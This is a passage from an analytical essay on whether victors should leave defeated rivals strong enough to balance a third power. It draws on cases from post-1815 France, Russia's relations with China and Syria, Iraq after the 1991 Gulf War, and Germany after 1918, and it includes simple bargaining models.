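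| | First Peace, May 1814 | Second Peace, November 1815 |
|---|---|---|
| Borders | Roughly those of 1792 | Roughly those of 1790 |
| Indemnity | None | 700 million francs over five years |
| Occupation | None | 150,000 men for up to five years, at France's expense |

The treaty allowed the allies to reconsider the occupation after three years. France arranged to pay what it still owed, partly with loans from foreign banks, and the last troops left in November 1818. At the same time, the four victors admitted France to their consultations but secretly renewed their alliance against it.

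Louis's government was much the same in 1814 and 1815, so the change of regime cannot by itself explain why the second peace held and the first did not. The change made leniency reasonable only when something protected the new regime. In 1815 the allies protected it by keeping an army in France, and each of the four powers promised another 60,000 men if France attacked that army. They had also sent Napoleon to St Helena, much farther away than Elba, and that alone might have made a large difference.

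### Why the peace lasted

After 1815, no great power fought another until the Crimean War, almost forty years later. The restoration of the Bourbons can explain only part of this peace, because a revolution overthrew them in 1830 and no general war followed.

Exhaustion explains the peace less well than it seems to. Castlereagh thought in December 1814 that Prussia's empty treasury made war more likely, since Prussia could not afford to stay armed and wait. France had as much reason as any country to be tired of fighting, yet it was at war again a few months later. Poverty and war-weariness may well have restrained governments in the 1820s, but they are a less convincing explanation for peace in the 1840s.

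Regular consultation fits the dates better. The four victors agreed in November 1815 to meet periodically, and although the large congresses ended in the 1820s, the powers kept holding conferences on particular crises. When Belgium revolted against Dutch rule in 1830, they settled its future at a conference in London that included France. But Belgium was also the one place Liverpool had been sure Britain would fight for. French restraint there could have come from the conference, from fear of another coalition or from both, and the outcome alone doesn't show which.

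France did eventually fight Russia alongside Britain, when Napoleon III sent the French army in 1854. He was a nephew of the first Napoleon, whose family the allies had excluded from the French throne forever in 1815.

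## Whether the spared rival will oppose the third power: Russia, China and Syria

Castlereagh wanted Prussia as a counterweight to Russia, but Prussia took Russia's side. Anyone who spares a rival runs the same risk, because the rival decides for itself whom its forces will oppose. Two recent proposals depend on whom Russia would oppose. One is that the West should preserve Russia as a check on China. The other, which Israel reportedly put to Washington in 2025, is that Russia should keep its bases in Syria as a check on Turkey.

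### When a rival's strength counts

The threshold of 50 units in the earlier three-state example (140 for the third power, 90 for the victor, 70 for the rival) assumed that the rival's strength would count against the third power. Now let *d* be the fraction that does, and *s* the fraction that helps the third power instead. The third power is held in check only if

90 + 70*d* ≥ 140 + 70*s*, which means *d* − *s* ≥ 5/7.

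So about 71% of the rival's strength has to count against the third power, after subtracting whatever helps that power. If the rival stays out, both fractions are zero and the gap is 50, the same as if the victor had destroyed the rival's forces. If 20 of the rival's 70 units help the third power, the gap grows to 70 and the victor would have been better off disarming the rival.

A victor can look for evidence in peacetime of whether the spared rival will oppose the third power. The number of troops the third power keeps on the rival's border is probably a better guide to what the third power fears than anything the rival says.

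Four tests help to predict whether a rival will use its strength against the third power. The most useful is whether the two already have a quarrel, as Carthage and Rome did after Carthage lost Sicily, because outsiders can rarely create one. A shared border also helps, since the third power then has to guard it. The rival's forces must be where they can threaten the third power. The French army that Castlereagh wanted near Strasbourg could threaten Prussia, but it was a long way from Russia. Finally, the third power must be unable to make the rival a better offer, as the British cabinet feared Alexander might make to France.

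A rival can pass all four tests when the victor decides to spare it and fail them ten years later.

### Kissinger's case for preserving Russia

Henry Kissinger, a former American secretary of state, made the best-known recent argument for leaving Russia strong in *How to avoid another world war* (2022). He proposed a ceasefire in Ukraine under which Russia would withdraw to the line where the fighting had started that February. The two sides could negotiate afterwards over the territory Russia had held since 2014, including Crimea, and a peace process would link Ukraine to NATO in some form. He rejected the idea of "a Russia rendered impotent by the war", saying that Russia had contributed to the global equilibrium and the balance of power for more than five hundred years.

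Kissinger never says that Russia should be kept as a counterweight to China, though this sounds like an argument for it. He mentions China once, as one of the countries opposing Russia's nuclear threats. He mostly describes the dangers of disorder. If Russia broke up or could no longer act strategically, its territory, which spans eleven time zones and holds thousands of nuclear weapons, might become a "contested vacuum". Its peoples might fight one another, and other countries might press their claims by force. He doesn't name those countries, but China could be one of them.

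Fear of chaos, the motive that was hard to rule out in Hiero's case, justifies tolerating less military capability than balancing does. It is a reason to want a Russian government that can control its territory and its warheads. Such a government needs an army, but not necessarily one that can invade its neighbours.

The Alphen Group's *kontesting kissinger* (2023), a commentary from a network of strategists, accepts that the coming years are uncertain but questions why that justifies preserving such a revisionist Russia. The objection is good if Russia's neighbours are weak. But Kissinger was counting on a strong Ukraine, which he said had acquired one of the largest and most effective land armies in Europe. Like Wellington's proposal in 1815, his would leave a dangerous state intact while its neighbours prepared for the day it recovered.

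Kissinger's proposal offered Russia a place in the equilibrium if it gave up its recent conquests. *Russian Commentators' Responses To Kissinger Peace Proposal* (2022), published by MEMRI, an institute that translates foreign media, describes the commentators' replies as ranging from politely dismissive to scathing.

### The "reverse Kissinger"

The "reverse Kissinger", debated since 2025, is a more ambitious idea. In the early 1970s the United States approached China, then the weaker of its two communist rivals, to put pressure on the Soviet Union. Russia is now weaker than China, so the United States would approach Russia to put pressure on China. Kissinger himself told Nixon in February 1972, a few days before the president left for Beijing, that in twenty years a wise successor would lean towards the Russians against the Chinese.

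Donald Trump said shortly before the 2024 election that he would have to "un-unite" Russia and China. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, was more cautious in a February 2025 interview. He thought it would be bad for the United States if Russia became China's permanent junior partner, because two nuclear powers would then be aligned against it. But he doubted that Washington could ever fully separate them, and he did not want them to fight each other.

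Rubio was describing a Russia that helps China less, not one that opposes China. In the example, if 20 of the rival's units are helping the third power, persuading the rival to stop would narrow the gap from 70 to 50, but so would destroying the rival's forces. The prospect of a neutral Russia is therefore a reason to seek better relations with it. It is a reason to leave Russia's forces intact only if Russia would go on to oppose China, or if weakening those forces would not be worth it.

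In practice, Washington could also pursue either policy without the other. It could ease sanctions and restore diplomatic contacts while still helping Ukraine destroy Russian tanks, or keep every sanction in place but stop short of helping Ukraine break the Russian army.

Russia's nuclear arsenal makes the second policy harder to justify as balancing. Nobody expects the war in Ukraine to eliminate the arsenal, and Kissinger himself observed that Russia's defeats had not ended its global nuclear reach. So whatever protection the arsenal gives Russia against China would survive a conventional defeat. The capability at issue is mainly the army, most of which Russia has been using in Europe.

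### Would Russia oppose China?

Of the four tests, Russia clearly passes only the one about borders. It shares more than 4,000 kilometres of frontier with China.

The Soviet Union and China were already in a serious quarrel when Kissinger first went to Beijing in 1971. Moscow had withdrawn its advisers from China in 1960, Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in the Ussuri river in 1969, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had about forty divisions near the border. American diplomacy took advantage of the split but did not cause it, which is the main historical objection to trying the same thing in reverse by courting Russia against China.

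That quarrel has no obvious equivalent today. Russia and China finished settling their border in 2008. In February 2022 they declared a friendship without limits, and Russia moved much of its Far Eastern army west for the invasion of Ukraine. Moving those troops would have been reckless if Russia had feared a Chinese attack. In Özgüler's terms, Russia has been directing very little of its conventional strength at China, so China has had little reason to direct its own at Russia.

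The last test is whether China can offer Russia more than the United States can, and the objection that Russia depends on China is strongest here. By 2024 China accounted for about a third of Russia's foreign trade, while Russia accounted for about 4% of China's. China buys Russian oil and gas and sells Russia the machine tools and electronics that its arms industry needs. The United States exports oil and gas itself, so it could not easily replace China as a customer. It could offer sanctions relief and concessions over Ukraine, but a later president might reimpose sanctions, and the concessions would be partly Ukraine's to make.

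Supporters reply that dependence on China gives Russia a reason to look for other partners. A Russian government with an American alternative could bargain harder over the price of its gas, even if it had no wish to confront China. They can add that the Soviet Union and China signed an alliance in 1950 and were openly hostile little more than a decade later, so the present friendship might not last either. Both replies are fair, but they don't justify large concessions in advance. The United States could keep its channels to Moscow open and wait for a quarrel to develop, as it did the first time.

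If Washington preserved Russia's army in the hope that it would later balance China, Russia's neighbours would live with the danger while the United States got most of the benefit. Hiero, by contrast, sent his own grain and bore the risk himself that Carthage would recover. Supporters answer that European countries together are rich enough to contain Russia, and that peace in Ukraine would free American forces for Asia. That may be true, but European governments would have to spend more on defence against Russia, so they would have less to contribute against China, and they might also be less willing to contribute. If the allied help it lost were worth as much as Russian neutrality, the United States would gain nothing.

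### What the three governments did

China appears to see Russian strength as an asset. In February 2025, on the third anniversary of the invasion of Ukraine, Xi Jinping told Vladimir Putin that no third party could influence their relationship. That July, according to officials briefed on the meeting, Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi told the EU's foreign policy chief that China could not accept a Russian defeat in Ukraine, because the United States might then turn its full attention to China. If the account is accurate, China was arguing for keeping Russia as a counterweight, with the United States as the third power.

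Washington's policy was less consistent. Trump hosted Putin in Alaska in August 2025. Less than three weeks later, Putin attended a military parade in Beijing, and Russia's Gazprom announced a memorandum on a second large gas pipeline to China, although the two sides had not agreed on a price. Trump complained online that the United States appeared to have lost both India and Russia to China. In October he imposed sanctions on Russia's two largest oil companies. But a draft American peace plan that leaked in November would have capped Ukraine's army at 600,000 without capping Russia's, and brought Russia back into the world economy.

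The draft plan would have left Russia's forces intact, but it does not give balancing China as the reason. Trump wanted to end the war and often spoke of doing business with Russia, and either motive would explain the terms. Rubio's interview is better evidence that someone in the administration was thinking about China, though he had said he expected only limited results. By the end of 2025, Russia had accepted the American contacts but had not visibly opposed China in return.

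### Israel, Turkey and the Russian bases in Syria

The Syrian case is smaller, but the reported motive is much clearer. Russia had fought for President Bashar al-Assad since 2015 and had an air base at Hmeimim and a naval base at Tartus, both on the Mediterranean coast. Islamist rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and Turkey was a close ally of the new government.

In February 2025 Gebeily and Pamuk of Reuters reported, citing four anonymous people familiar with the efforts, that Israel was lobbying the United States to keep Syria weak and decentralised, and to let Russia keep both bases to contain Turkey. Israeli officials had presented their views in Washington that month and later to members of Congress visiting Israel. Two of the sources said that an Israeli "white paper" with the main points had reached some senior American officials. At one meeting some participants were surprised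 and argued that Turkey, as a NATO member, would be a better guarantor of Israel's security, but the Israelis were adamant that it would not.

Israel has not confirmed this account, and the prime minister's office did not immediately respond to the reporters. In an interview with the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI, *Посол прокомментировал утечки о роли Израиля в сохранении российских баз в Сирии*, Israel's ambassador in Moscow said that the two countries discussed Russia's role in Syria, but declined to give details. Even so, several sources with knowledge of the talks named the third power at the time, which is stronger evidence than Kissinger's essay provides for China.

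Israel had some reason to tolerate Russian troops. Newsbomb's *Το νέο δίλημμα του Ισραήλ στη Συρία*, a Greek summary of an analysis by the Jerusalem Post's Herb Keinon, describes how Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu flew to Moscow in September 2015, nine days before Russia's first air strikes in Syria. He and Putin discussed how to keep their aircraft from clashing. For almost ten years afterward, Russia left Israel free to attack Iranian and Hezbollah targets as long as Assad's rule was safe. This arrangement is good evidence that Russian bases did Israel little harm, but it does not show that Russia would use them to hold back Turkey.

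There were reasons to doubt that Russia would oppose Turkey. The two had supported opposite sides in the civil war, but Assad's fall removed their main dispute. Russia had not intervened to save him, so it was unlikely to confront Turkey for Israel's sake. Israel and Turkey were also each hoping that Russia would restrain the other. Turkey received the Russian foreign minister in the same week as the Reuters report, and a source in the Turkish president's party told Gebeily and Pamuk that the visit was partly meant to balance Israeli measures in Syria.

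Russia's naval force in the Mediterranean was also shrinking. After 2018 Russia had kept at least two submarines and ten surface ships there. By the autumn of 2025, according to Defense News' *NATO sees Russian naval presence wane in the Mediterranean* (2025), the average was only a few vessels. A NATO official blamed this partly on the loss of Tartus as a place to resupply and repair ships. In December 2025 Russia's deputy foreign minister told RTVI that both of its bases in Syria were still operating, so Russia had presumably kept a presence at Tartus but could not use it as before.

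The following summer, Russia had no warships in the Mediterranean for two months, until early September, according to a NATO source cited in Volny.centrum.cz's *Rusové se vypařili* (2026), a Czech report based on the American outlet Breaking Defense. One of several explanations is that Turkey restricts the passage of warring states' warships through its straits, so Russia cannot rotate ships out of the Black Sea as it normally would. A Russian fleet meant to contain Turkey therefore depended partly on Turkey's permission to reach the Mediterranean.

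Russia's bases in Syria survived in reduced form. On 9 August 2026, after about eighteen months of negotiation, Syria announced a memorandum with Russia. Syria would take over Hmeimim airport and the commercial berth at Tartus, and the military facilities would become joint training centres within three months. Associated Press' *Syria will take back control from Russia of 2 key Mediterranean bases* (2026) presents this as Russia giving up control. Reuters' *Russia to retain forces in Syria* (2026), citing a Syrian source, emphasises that Russian troops will stay. LB.ua's *Росія домовилася із новою владою Сирії що збереже свої військові бази* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that the Russian navy keeps access to Tartus and that the armed forces may keep using the airfield. These accounts are compatible if Syria has formal control and Russia has permission to remain.

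None of them credits Israel with the outcome. Moscow and Damascus negotiated it, and Syria's new leaders had wanted good relations with Russia as well as with the United States and Europe. Israel also did not get the weak Syria it had reportedly asked for, since Washington lifted most of its sanctions on the country. The memorandum may work against Israel. LB.ua reports that Russian specialists will help train the new Syrian army, and Israeli officials had warned the Americans that this army might one day attack Israel.

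The location of Russian forces in Syria matters as much as their number. According to Ensonhaber's *'İsrail, Rus güçlerinin Suriye'nin güneyine konuşlanmasını engelliyor' iddiası*, a Turkish report of a story in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, Israel blocked a plan to station Russian forces in southern Syria. An unnamed Israeli source said the plan was meant to limit Israel's freedom of action, and the Syrian government reportedly supported it for that reason. The claim is third-hand and needs caution, but if it is right, Israel wanted Russian soldiers on the coast, where they might inconvenience Turkey, and not near its own border, where they would have been a counterweight to Israel.

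On 18 August, nine days after the memorandum, Israel carried out eight air strikes on the Abu al-Duhur air base, about 70 kilometres from the Turkish border. *Нетаньяху* (Колиниченко, 2026), a report for the Russian state news site Vesti, quotes Netanyahu as saying Israel would not tolerate a Turkish military presence in Syria. His office accused Syria of permitting Turkish troops to use a base near Aleppo. Russian forces were still in Syria, but Israel was using its own aircraft to keep Turkey out.

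## Deciding how much force to leave: Iraq in 1991

Even if a victor is sure its rival will oppose the third power, it has to decide how strong to leave the rival. The earlier three-state example gave only a lower limit, which was the gap between the third power's strength and the victor's. There is usually an upper limit too, because an army that can hold off a large enemy may also be able to overrun a small neighbour. In 1991 the United States wanted a defeated Iraq to keep enough force to resist Iran, the third power, but too little to invade Kuwait again.

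### Two limits on one army

Suppose an attacker needs *k* times the defender's strength to win. If Iran has strength *I* and Iraq keeps *R*, Iraq can hold off Iran when *R* ≥ *I*/*k*. If Iraq's southern neighbours have strength *N* between them, they can hold off Iraq when *R* ≤ *kN*. Some value of *R* satisfies both conditions only if

*N* ≥ *I*/*k*².

Soldiers often use three as a rule of thumb for *k*. If Iran has 90, an invented figure, Iraq must keep at least 30. If the neighbours have 5, they can resist an Iraqi army of 15 at most, so any army strong enough to stop Iran is too strong for them. A solution exists only if they have at least 10, and with exactly 10, Iraq would have to keep exactly 30.

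Geography made the problem worse. Iran directed its largest offensives of the 1980s at Basra, Iraq's second city, which is only about 50 kilometres from Kuwait. Iraq needed tanks near Basra to stop them, and tanks stationed there could reach Kuwait within hours.

An outside power can widen the range by defending the neighbours itself. If the United States kept 20 units in the Gulf, the neighbours' defence would rise from 5 units to 25, and Iraq could keep anything from 30 to 75. But those American forces might also deter Iran, and the United States would then need Iraq's army much less.

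### How Iraq became too strong

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, and by 1982 it was losing. The United States began helping Iraq that year to stop Iran from dominating the Gulf (Stieb 2021, *A Hope, Not a Policy*). Over the next six years it provided trade credits, licences for technology with military uses and intelligence on Iranian forces, and it tried to stop other countries from arming Iran. But most of Iraq's tanks came from the Soviet Union and China, so Washington had little control over the size of Iraq's army.

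When the war ended in August 1988, Iran was much weaker and Iraq had the strongest army in the Gulf. Critics in Congress argued that the reason for supporting Iraq had gone, but President George H. W. Bush continued the policy. In October 1989 he signed National Security Directive 26, which proposed economic and political incentives to moderate Iraq's behaviour. According to Stieb, the directive was also meant to keep Iraq as a bulwark against Iran and the Soviet Union. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, and his aide Richard Haass admitted to the president in April 1990 that the incentives had not worked so far, but they saw little alternative to continuing. Scowcroft later told Frontline's *Oral History* that the policy had been "first of all a balance between Iran and Iraq".

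Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Less than two weeks later, Saddam Hussein accepted the border terms with Iran that he had gone to war to overturn, which allowed him to move troops from the Iranian front to the south. The United States had treated Iraq as a counterweight to Iran, but Iraq settled with Iran so that it could keep Kuwait. Haass thought the collapse of the regional balance in 1988 had made the invasion possible. Ronald Reagan, who had begun the policy, said, "We committed a boner with regard to Iraq," as quoted in The New York Review of Books.

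### What the United States meant to leave

American officials wanted a postwar Iraq strong enough to defend itself but too weak to threaten its neighbours, which they called the "Goldilocks outcome". In December 1990 Chas Freeman, the ambassador to Saudi Arabia, advised avoiding a power vacuum by preserving Iraq's ability to defend itself. The following month Haass warned that a collapse could expose Iraq to "the predatory ambitions of its immediate neighbors". In the documents Stieb quotes on this point, no one specifies how many tanks or divisions Iraq should keep.

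National Security Directive 54, from January 1991, ordered the destruction of Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, its command system and the Republican Guard. The Guard was Saddam's best force, and three of its divisions had led the invasion of Kuwait. According to the military historian Bourque, it began in the 1970s and expanded during the war with Iran. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition, told his subordinates in November 1990 that when they had finished with the Guard, "I don't want them to exist as a military organization".

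Destroying the Guard would still have left a counterweight to Iran. Scowcroft recalled that Iraq had more than 20 other divisions in the north that took no part in the war. If the plan had worked, Iraq would have lost the troops most useful for attacking Kuwait but kept a large, mediocre army to defend its border with Iran.

Haass also wanted to restrict what kinds of weapons Iraq had and where it put them. In December 1990 he proposed that Iraq earn relief from sanctions by reducing its conventional arms, pulling the rest back from the Kuwaiti border, giving up chemical and biological weapons and accepting nuclear inspections. The UN Security Council's ceasefire resolution of April 1991 included much of this disarmament programme and banned Iraqi ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. That limit protected Israel and most of Saudi Arabia, but it did the opposite of what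 balancing Iran required, because Iraqi missiles could still reach Kuwait City and could no longer reach Tehran.

### How the Republican Guard got away

The ground war began on 24 February. Marines and Arab troops advanced into Kuwait from the south, while two American corps swung through the desert to the west to trap the Republican Guard near Basra. The Iraqi front collapsed within hours, and the Guard used some brigades to cover the retreat of the rest.

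Two American accounts blame the Republican Guard's escape on different military mistakes. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Pushing Them Out the Back Door* (1993), an excerpt from a book by a supporter of military reform, criticises VII Corps, which was assigned to destroy the Guard. The corps kept stopping to refuel and to keep its divisions in line, so it pushed the Guard north instead of getting behind it.

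Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Escape* (2003) blames the Guard's escape on the Army's coordination with the air force. On 27 February the corps commanders moved the line beyond which aircraft could attack freely too far forward. This left most of the Guard on the near side, where pilots needed guidance from controllers who were not in contact with the retreating units. In the five areas that held most of the Guard, air strikes fell from 161 on 25 February to 54 on the 27th.

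That evening Schwarzkopf told reporters in Riyadh that "the gates are closed", although he said he had no ground forces blocking the Basra road. General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, advised Bush that the war could stop. Schwarzkopf had wanted to attack again the next morning, but after asking for more time he agreed to a ceasefire, which took effect at 8 a.m. on 28 February, 100 hours after the ground attack began.

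Estimates of what survived vary widely. On 2 March the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported an American commander's claim that his attack had wiped out three Iraqi divisions, including the Guard's Medina Division. Later accounts credit the coalition with destroying much less.

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Colin Powell on 27 February, as Scowcroft remembered it | Two or three Iraqi divisions still organised |
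| Los Angeles Times, March 1991 | Medina Division wiped out, heavy losses in another Guard division |
| U.S. Naval Institute, 1993 | Perhaps as many as 4.5 of 7 Guard divisions escaped |
| Frontline's interviewer | About 50% of the Guard's armour escaped |
| Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2003 | Most Guard units returned safely |

These figures measure different things. A division can escape after losing half its tanks. The sources also disagree on how many divisions the Guard had; Air & Space Forces Magazine counts six. Many of the battles were against brigades left behind as a screen, which may be why commanders thought they had destroyed whole divisions. The later estimates suggest that between half and two-thirds of the Guard escaped, depending on whether one counts armour or divisions.

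The type of unit also matters. Before the ground war, coalition planners estimated that the Guard's three armoured divisions retained 54% to 77% of their original strength, and its three motorised infantry divisions 83% to 100%. Infantry would be less useful than tanks for invading a neighbour, but it was well suited to retaking Iraqi cities.

### How far Iran influenced the decisions

Nothing in Scowcroft's account of the ceasefire suggests that anyone wanted to save the Republican Guard for use against Iran. He had telephoned a senior British official that day because he was afraid the war would end too early, and he told Frontline he would have been happy to see the Iraqis lose all their armour and artillery. He and his colleagues knew that completing the encirclement would take another day. But Powell had reported that they had achieved their objectives, and television was showing burnt-out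 vehicles along the road from Kuwait. Scowcroft said that "we did not want to look like butchers". He also doubted that another 24 hours would have made much difference.

The decision not to march on Baghdad is a more plausible example of balancing. In *Why We Didn't Remove Saddam* (1998), Bush and Scowcroft wrote that they did not want Iraq to break up and were concerned about "the long-term balance of power at the head of the Gulf". But they also said an occupation would have caused too many deaths, destroyed the coalition and exceeded the UN mandate. American forces might not have found Saddam, since they had struggled to find Manuel Noriega in Panama, a country they knew far better.

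These other reasons would probably have been enough without Iran. Stieb finds no significant dissent within the administration about avoiding an occupation, and the Senate had authorised even the limited war by only 52 votes to 47. Paul Wolfowitz, then a senior Pentagon official, thought the narrow vote had discouraged the administration from considering larger aims, according to the Middle East Intelligence Bulletin (2001). *Not Marching on Baghdad Was the Right Thing to Do*, a defence of the decision in The Christian Science Monitor, lists the balance with Iran fifth among its reasons.

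Bush also had written grounds for going further. Directive 54 said that replacing Iraq's leadership would become an explicit American objective if Iraq destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Iraqi troops set hundreds of wells on fire, but Bush still did not make removing Saddam an aim of the war.

Historians disagree about how much the administration wanted Saddam gone. Stieb argues that officials hoped for his removal but never made it policy, because they doubted that a successor would be much better and feared that a weaker one could not hold Iraq together. *The Gulf War's Afterlife*, an article based on Iraqi and American archives, argues that Bush and his advisers wanted to change the regime but assumed that a precision strike or Iraqis themselves would do it. In both accounts, officials saw Iraq and its army as the counterweight and preferred that another general lead them.

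The coalition's members badly misjudged how likely Saddam was to fall after such a defeat. James Baker, who had been Bush's secretary of state, recalls in *Why the U.S. Didn't March to Baghdad* (1996) that they all expected it. But in January 1991 the CIA had reported that the regime appeared fully in control and that Saddam had put only his most loyal forces, mostly from the Guard, in Baghdad. Bush later admitted that he had miscalculated.

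### The helicopters and the uprisings

On 1 March Bush called on the Iraqi people to put Saddam aside. By then Shia Arabs in the south had begun to revolt, and the Kurds in the north soon followed. On 3 March Schwarzkopf met Iraqi generals at Safwan, near the Kuwaiti border, to arrange the military details of the ceasefire. The journalist Smyth notes that Schwarzkopf grounded Iraq's aeroplanes but allowed helicopters, which the Iraqis said they needed to carry their wounded and negotiators. In Scowcroft's account, the Iraqis said that the war had destroyed the roads and that they could not administer the country without flying.

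Iraq used armed helicopters against the rebels, and the Republican Guard retook the southern cities. The repression killed tens of thousands of people, and more than a million Kurds fled towards Turkey and Iran. Scowcroft had wanted to withdraw Iraq's permission to fly the helicopters, but the administration let it stand. He thought this was probably to support the commander in the field.

Iran mattered more in the decision not to help the rebels than in either of the earlier decisions. The CIA had repeatedly warned that a Shia government in Baghdad would probably align itself with Iran, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait preferred a weakened Sunni regime, even one led by Saddam. Scowcroft argued afterwards that the uprisings had saved Saddam, because generals who might have overthrown him rallied to keep the country together. He also said the Shia were fighting for independence from Iraq, though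 most of the southern rebels wanted to overthrow the government.

The uprisings showed that Iraq also needed troops to control its own territory, a use the two limits leave out. A force too weak to invade Kuwait could easily be strong enough to massacre Iraqis, and it might also be too weak to balance Iran. A speaker at *The Future of Iraq*, a Heritage Foundation forum held after the war, thought the imbalance now favoured some of Iraq's neighbours, the Syrians and Iranians.

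### Inspections and dual containment

After the war, the victors tried to set Iraq's strength at the right level by keeping sanctions in place until it disarmed. UN planners expected that eliminating its missiles and its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would take months. But Iraq was already obstructing inspectors by June 1991, and PBS reported that disarmament was still open-ended in mid-1998.

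Ordinary Iraqis bore much of the hardship. Coalition bombing had damaged or destroyed 17 of the country's 20 power plants, many of which supplied electricity for water treatment, and sanctions prevented Iraq from selling the oil that could have paid for repairs. *The Gulf War's Afterlife* argues that Washington missed at least two chances to separate disarmament from humanitarian relief, one in the summer of 1991 and another after Bill Clinton won the 1992 election.

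Iraq's role as a counterweight also made disarmament harder to verify. After his capture, Saddam told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. Any proof of weakness that satisfied the UN would also have informed Iran. By the late 1990s Iraq had few or no banned weapons left, but it still behaved as though it were hiding some.

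The Clinton administration gave up on using one Gulf power to balance the other. In 1993 Martin Indyk, who was responsible for the Middle East on the National Security Council staff, announced a policy of "dual containment", under which the United States would hold back both Iraq and Iran with sanctions and its own forces in the region. American troops were now protecting Iraq's neighbours from both countries.

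A writer in Middle East Quarterly defended the policy as cheap and effective. Tomahawk missiles cost about $1.1 million each, while the 1991 war had cost more than $60 billion. The writer also claimed that containing Iraq helped contain Iran. The sanctions probably did not, because they weakened a country hostile to Iran, but the American forces sent to watch Iraq could also be used against Iran. Dual containment kept Iraq out of Kuwait, but it required an American presence with no obvious end. Because Iran also had to worry about the United States, it is difficult to say how much Iraq's army helped restrain Iran in those years.

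### Iraq without its army

American forces overthrew Saddam in April 2003. On 23 May Paul Bremer, who ran the occupation, formally dissolved the Iraqi army, leaving several hundred thousand soldiers without jobs. Parties that had spent years in exile in Iran joined the new government. Members of the Badr militia, which Iran's Revolutionary Guards had organised to fight Saddam, took posts in the security services. When the jihadist group Islamic State captured Mosul in 2014, militias close to Iran led much of the fight against it, and the government later made them part of its official forces.

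The events after 2003 support the 1991 fear of a power vacuum much better than they support any particular estimate of how many divisions Iraq needed. Officials who worried about Iran in 1991 had predicted that if the Iraqi state collapsed, Iran would interfere through Shia groups, and it did. But Iran made its gains through parties and militias inside Iraq, without needing to defeat the Iraqi army, which by 2003 was less than half its 1990 size. Before the invasion, Iran had lacked access to Iraq because a hostile government controlled the country.

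Keeping the army might have limited the damage by leaving fewer armed men unemployed and less room for militias. Bremer's defenders reply that most soldiers had already deserted, and that recalling a mainly Sunni officer corps would have alienated the Shia and the Kurds. Even a large army would have done little to hold back Iran once the government commanding it was led by former exiles whom Iran had hosted. Washington would have needed rulers who would oppose Iran and whom most Iraqis would accept, and it had no such group ready in 1991 or 2003.

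The occupation of 2003 does not show what would have happened if Saddam had fallen in 1991. The coalition was larger in 1991, Iraq had not yet been through twelve years of sanctions, and the rebels or a disaffected general might have taken power without an American occupation. His fall could still have led to a civil war that Iran exploited.

The 1991 policy left Saddam in power under a settlement that required constant enforcement, and *The Gulf War's Afterlife* traces the 2003 invasion to the frustration this produced. If that is right, sparing Iraq delayed Iran's gains by twelve years but also helped cause them.

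## Whether a spared enemy can be held to its role: Germany after 1918 and after 1945

Iraq invaded Kuwait with an army it had built up, partly with American help, to fight Iran. Any spared rival could likewise turn its forces to its own purposes. The Western powers faced this danger with Germany after both world wars, when they wanted it weak but also worried about the communist state to its east. The military limits they set in 1919 had collapsed by 1935, but the army that West Germany began to build in 1955 never threatened its western neighbours.

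### Why a growing state cannot bind itself

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the standard account of the commitment problem, one reason states fight even when both know that war is wasteful. A state that expects to grow stronger cannot make a believable promise not to demand more later, because it will have a reason to break the promise once it is strong enough, and no higher authority can enforce it. Although both states would like such a promise to hold, the neighbour may therefore choose preventive war, meaning war begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

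Neither state in this model is mistaken about the other or especially greedy. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no attack. Fearon's example is 1914, when Austria and Germany worried that a more powerful Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

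Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives that an expected shift in power must be large compared with what fighting would destroy if it is to lead to war. Some invented numbers can illustrate how his assumptions apply to a victor and its beaten rival. Suppose the two dispute something worth 100 units a year, and a war would permanently destroy a tenth of it. If the victor fights now, it has a 90% chance of taking everything that is left, so war is worth 81 units a year to it. If it waits a year while the rival rearms, the rival's chance of winning rises from 10% to 40%. The rival can then demand 36 units a year, which is what it could expect from a war, and the victor keeps 64. Even if the victor has all 100 units during the year of waiting, fighting at once leaves it better off in total by the third year.

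Both would gain if the rival could promise never to ask for more than 15 units. The victor would keep 85, and the rival would have more than the 9 it could expect from an immediate war. But once the rival can get 36 by threatening to fight, it has no reason to settle for 15. Even without such a promise, the victor would do slightly better by waiting if an outside control kept the rival's chance of winning from rising above 21%, because the rival could then demand no more than 19 units.

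If a rearmed rival would hold back a third power, and this is worth more than 17 units a year to the victor, the victor should let the rival rearm even without a control. The risk is that the rival can gain its 36 units whether or not it ever opposes the third power.

Fearon mentions two solutions. A rising state can give away or limit the sources of its new strength, so that others have less reason to attack it. Or the declining state can somehow commit itself to fight later instead of giving in, which keeps its bargaining position from getting worse. After 1918, no state sustained either for long.

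### What the victors of 1918 left Germany

The Allies began using German soldiers against the Bolsheviks on the day the war ended. Clause 12 of the armistice let German troops in former Russian territory stay until the Allies thought it was time for them to leave, "having regard to the internal situation of those territories" (Hansard, 1918). The clause does not name the Bolsheviks, but the Baltic provinces would have been open to them if the Germans had left suddenly.

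German volunteers helped drive the Bolsheviks out of Riga in May 1919. But German forces had overthrown the British-backed Latvian government the month before, and in June they fought the Estonians. The Allies told them to leave. The last units went home in December, after Latvian troops and Allied warships had beaten a mostly German force outside Riga. The Germans had opposed the third power for a few months, but they had also tried to take control of Latvia.

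David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, wrote the best-known argument for a lenient peace. In his Fontainebleau Memorandum of 25 March 1919, reprinted in a newspaper in the Papers Past archive, he said the greatest danger was that "Germany may throw in her lot with Bolshevism" and put its resources and organising ability at the revolutionaries' disposal. This is not quite the balancing argument, because a neutral Germany would have been enough to avoid that danger.

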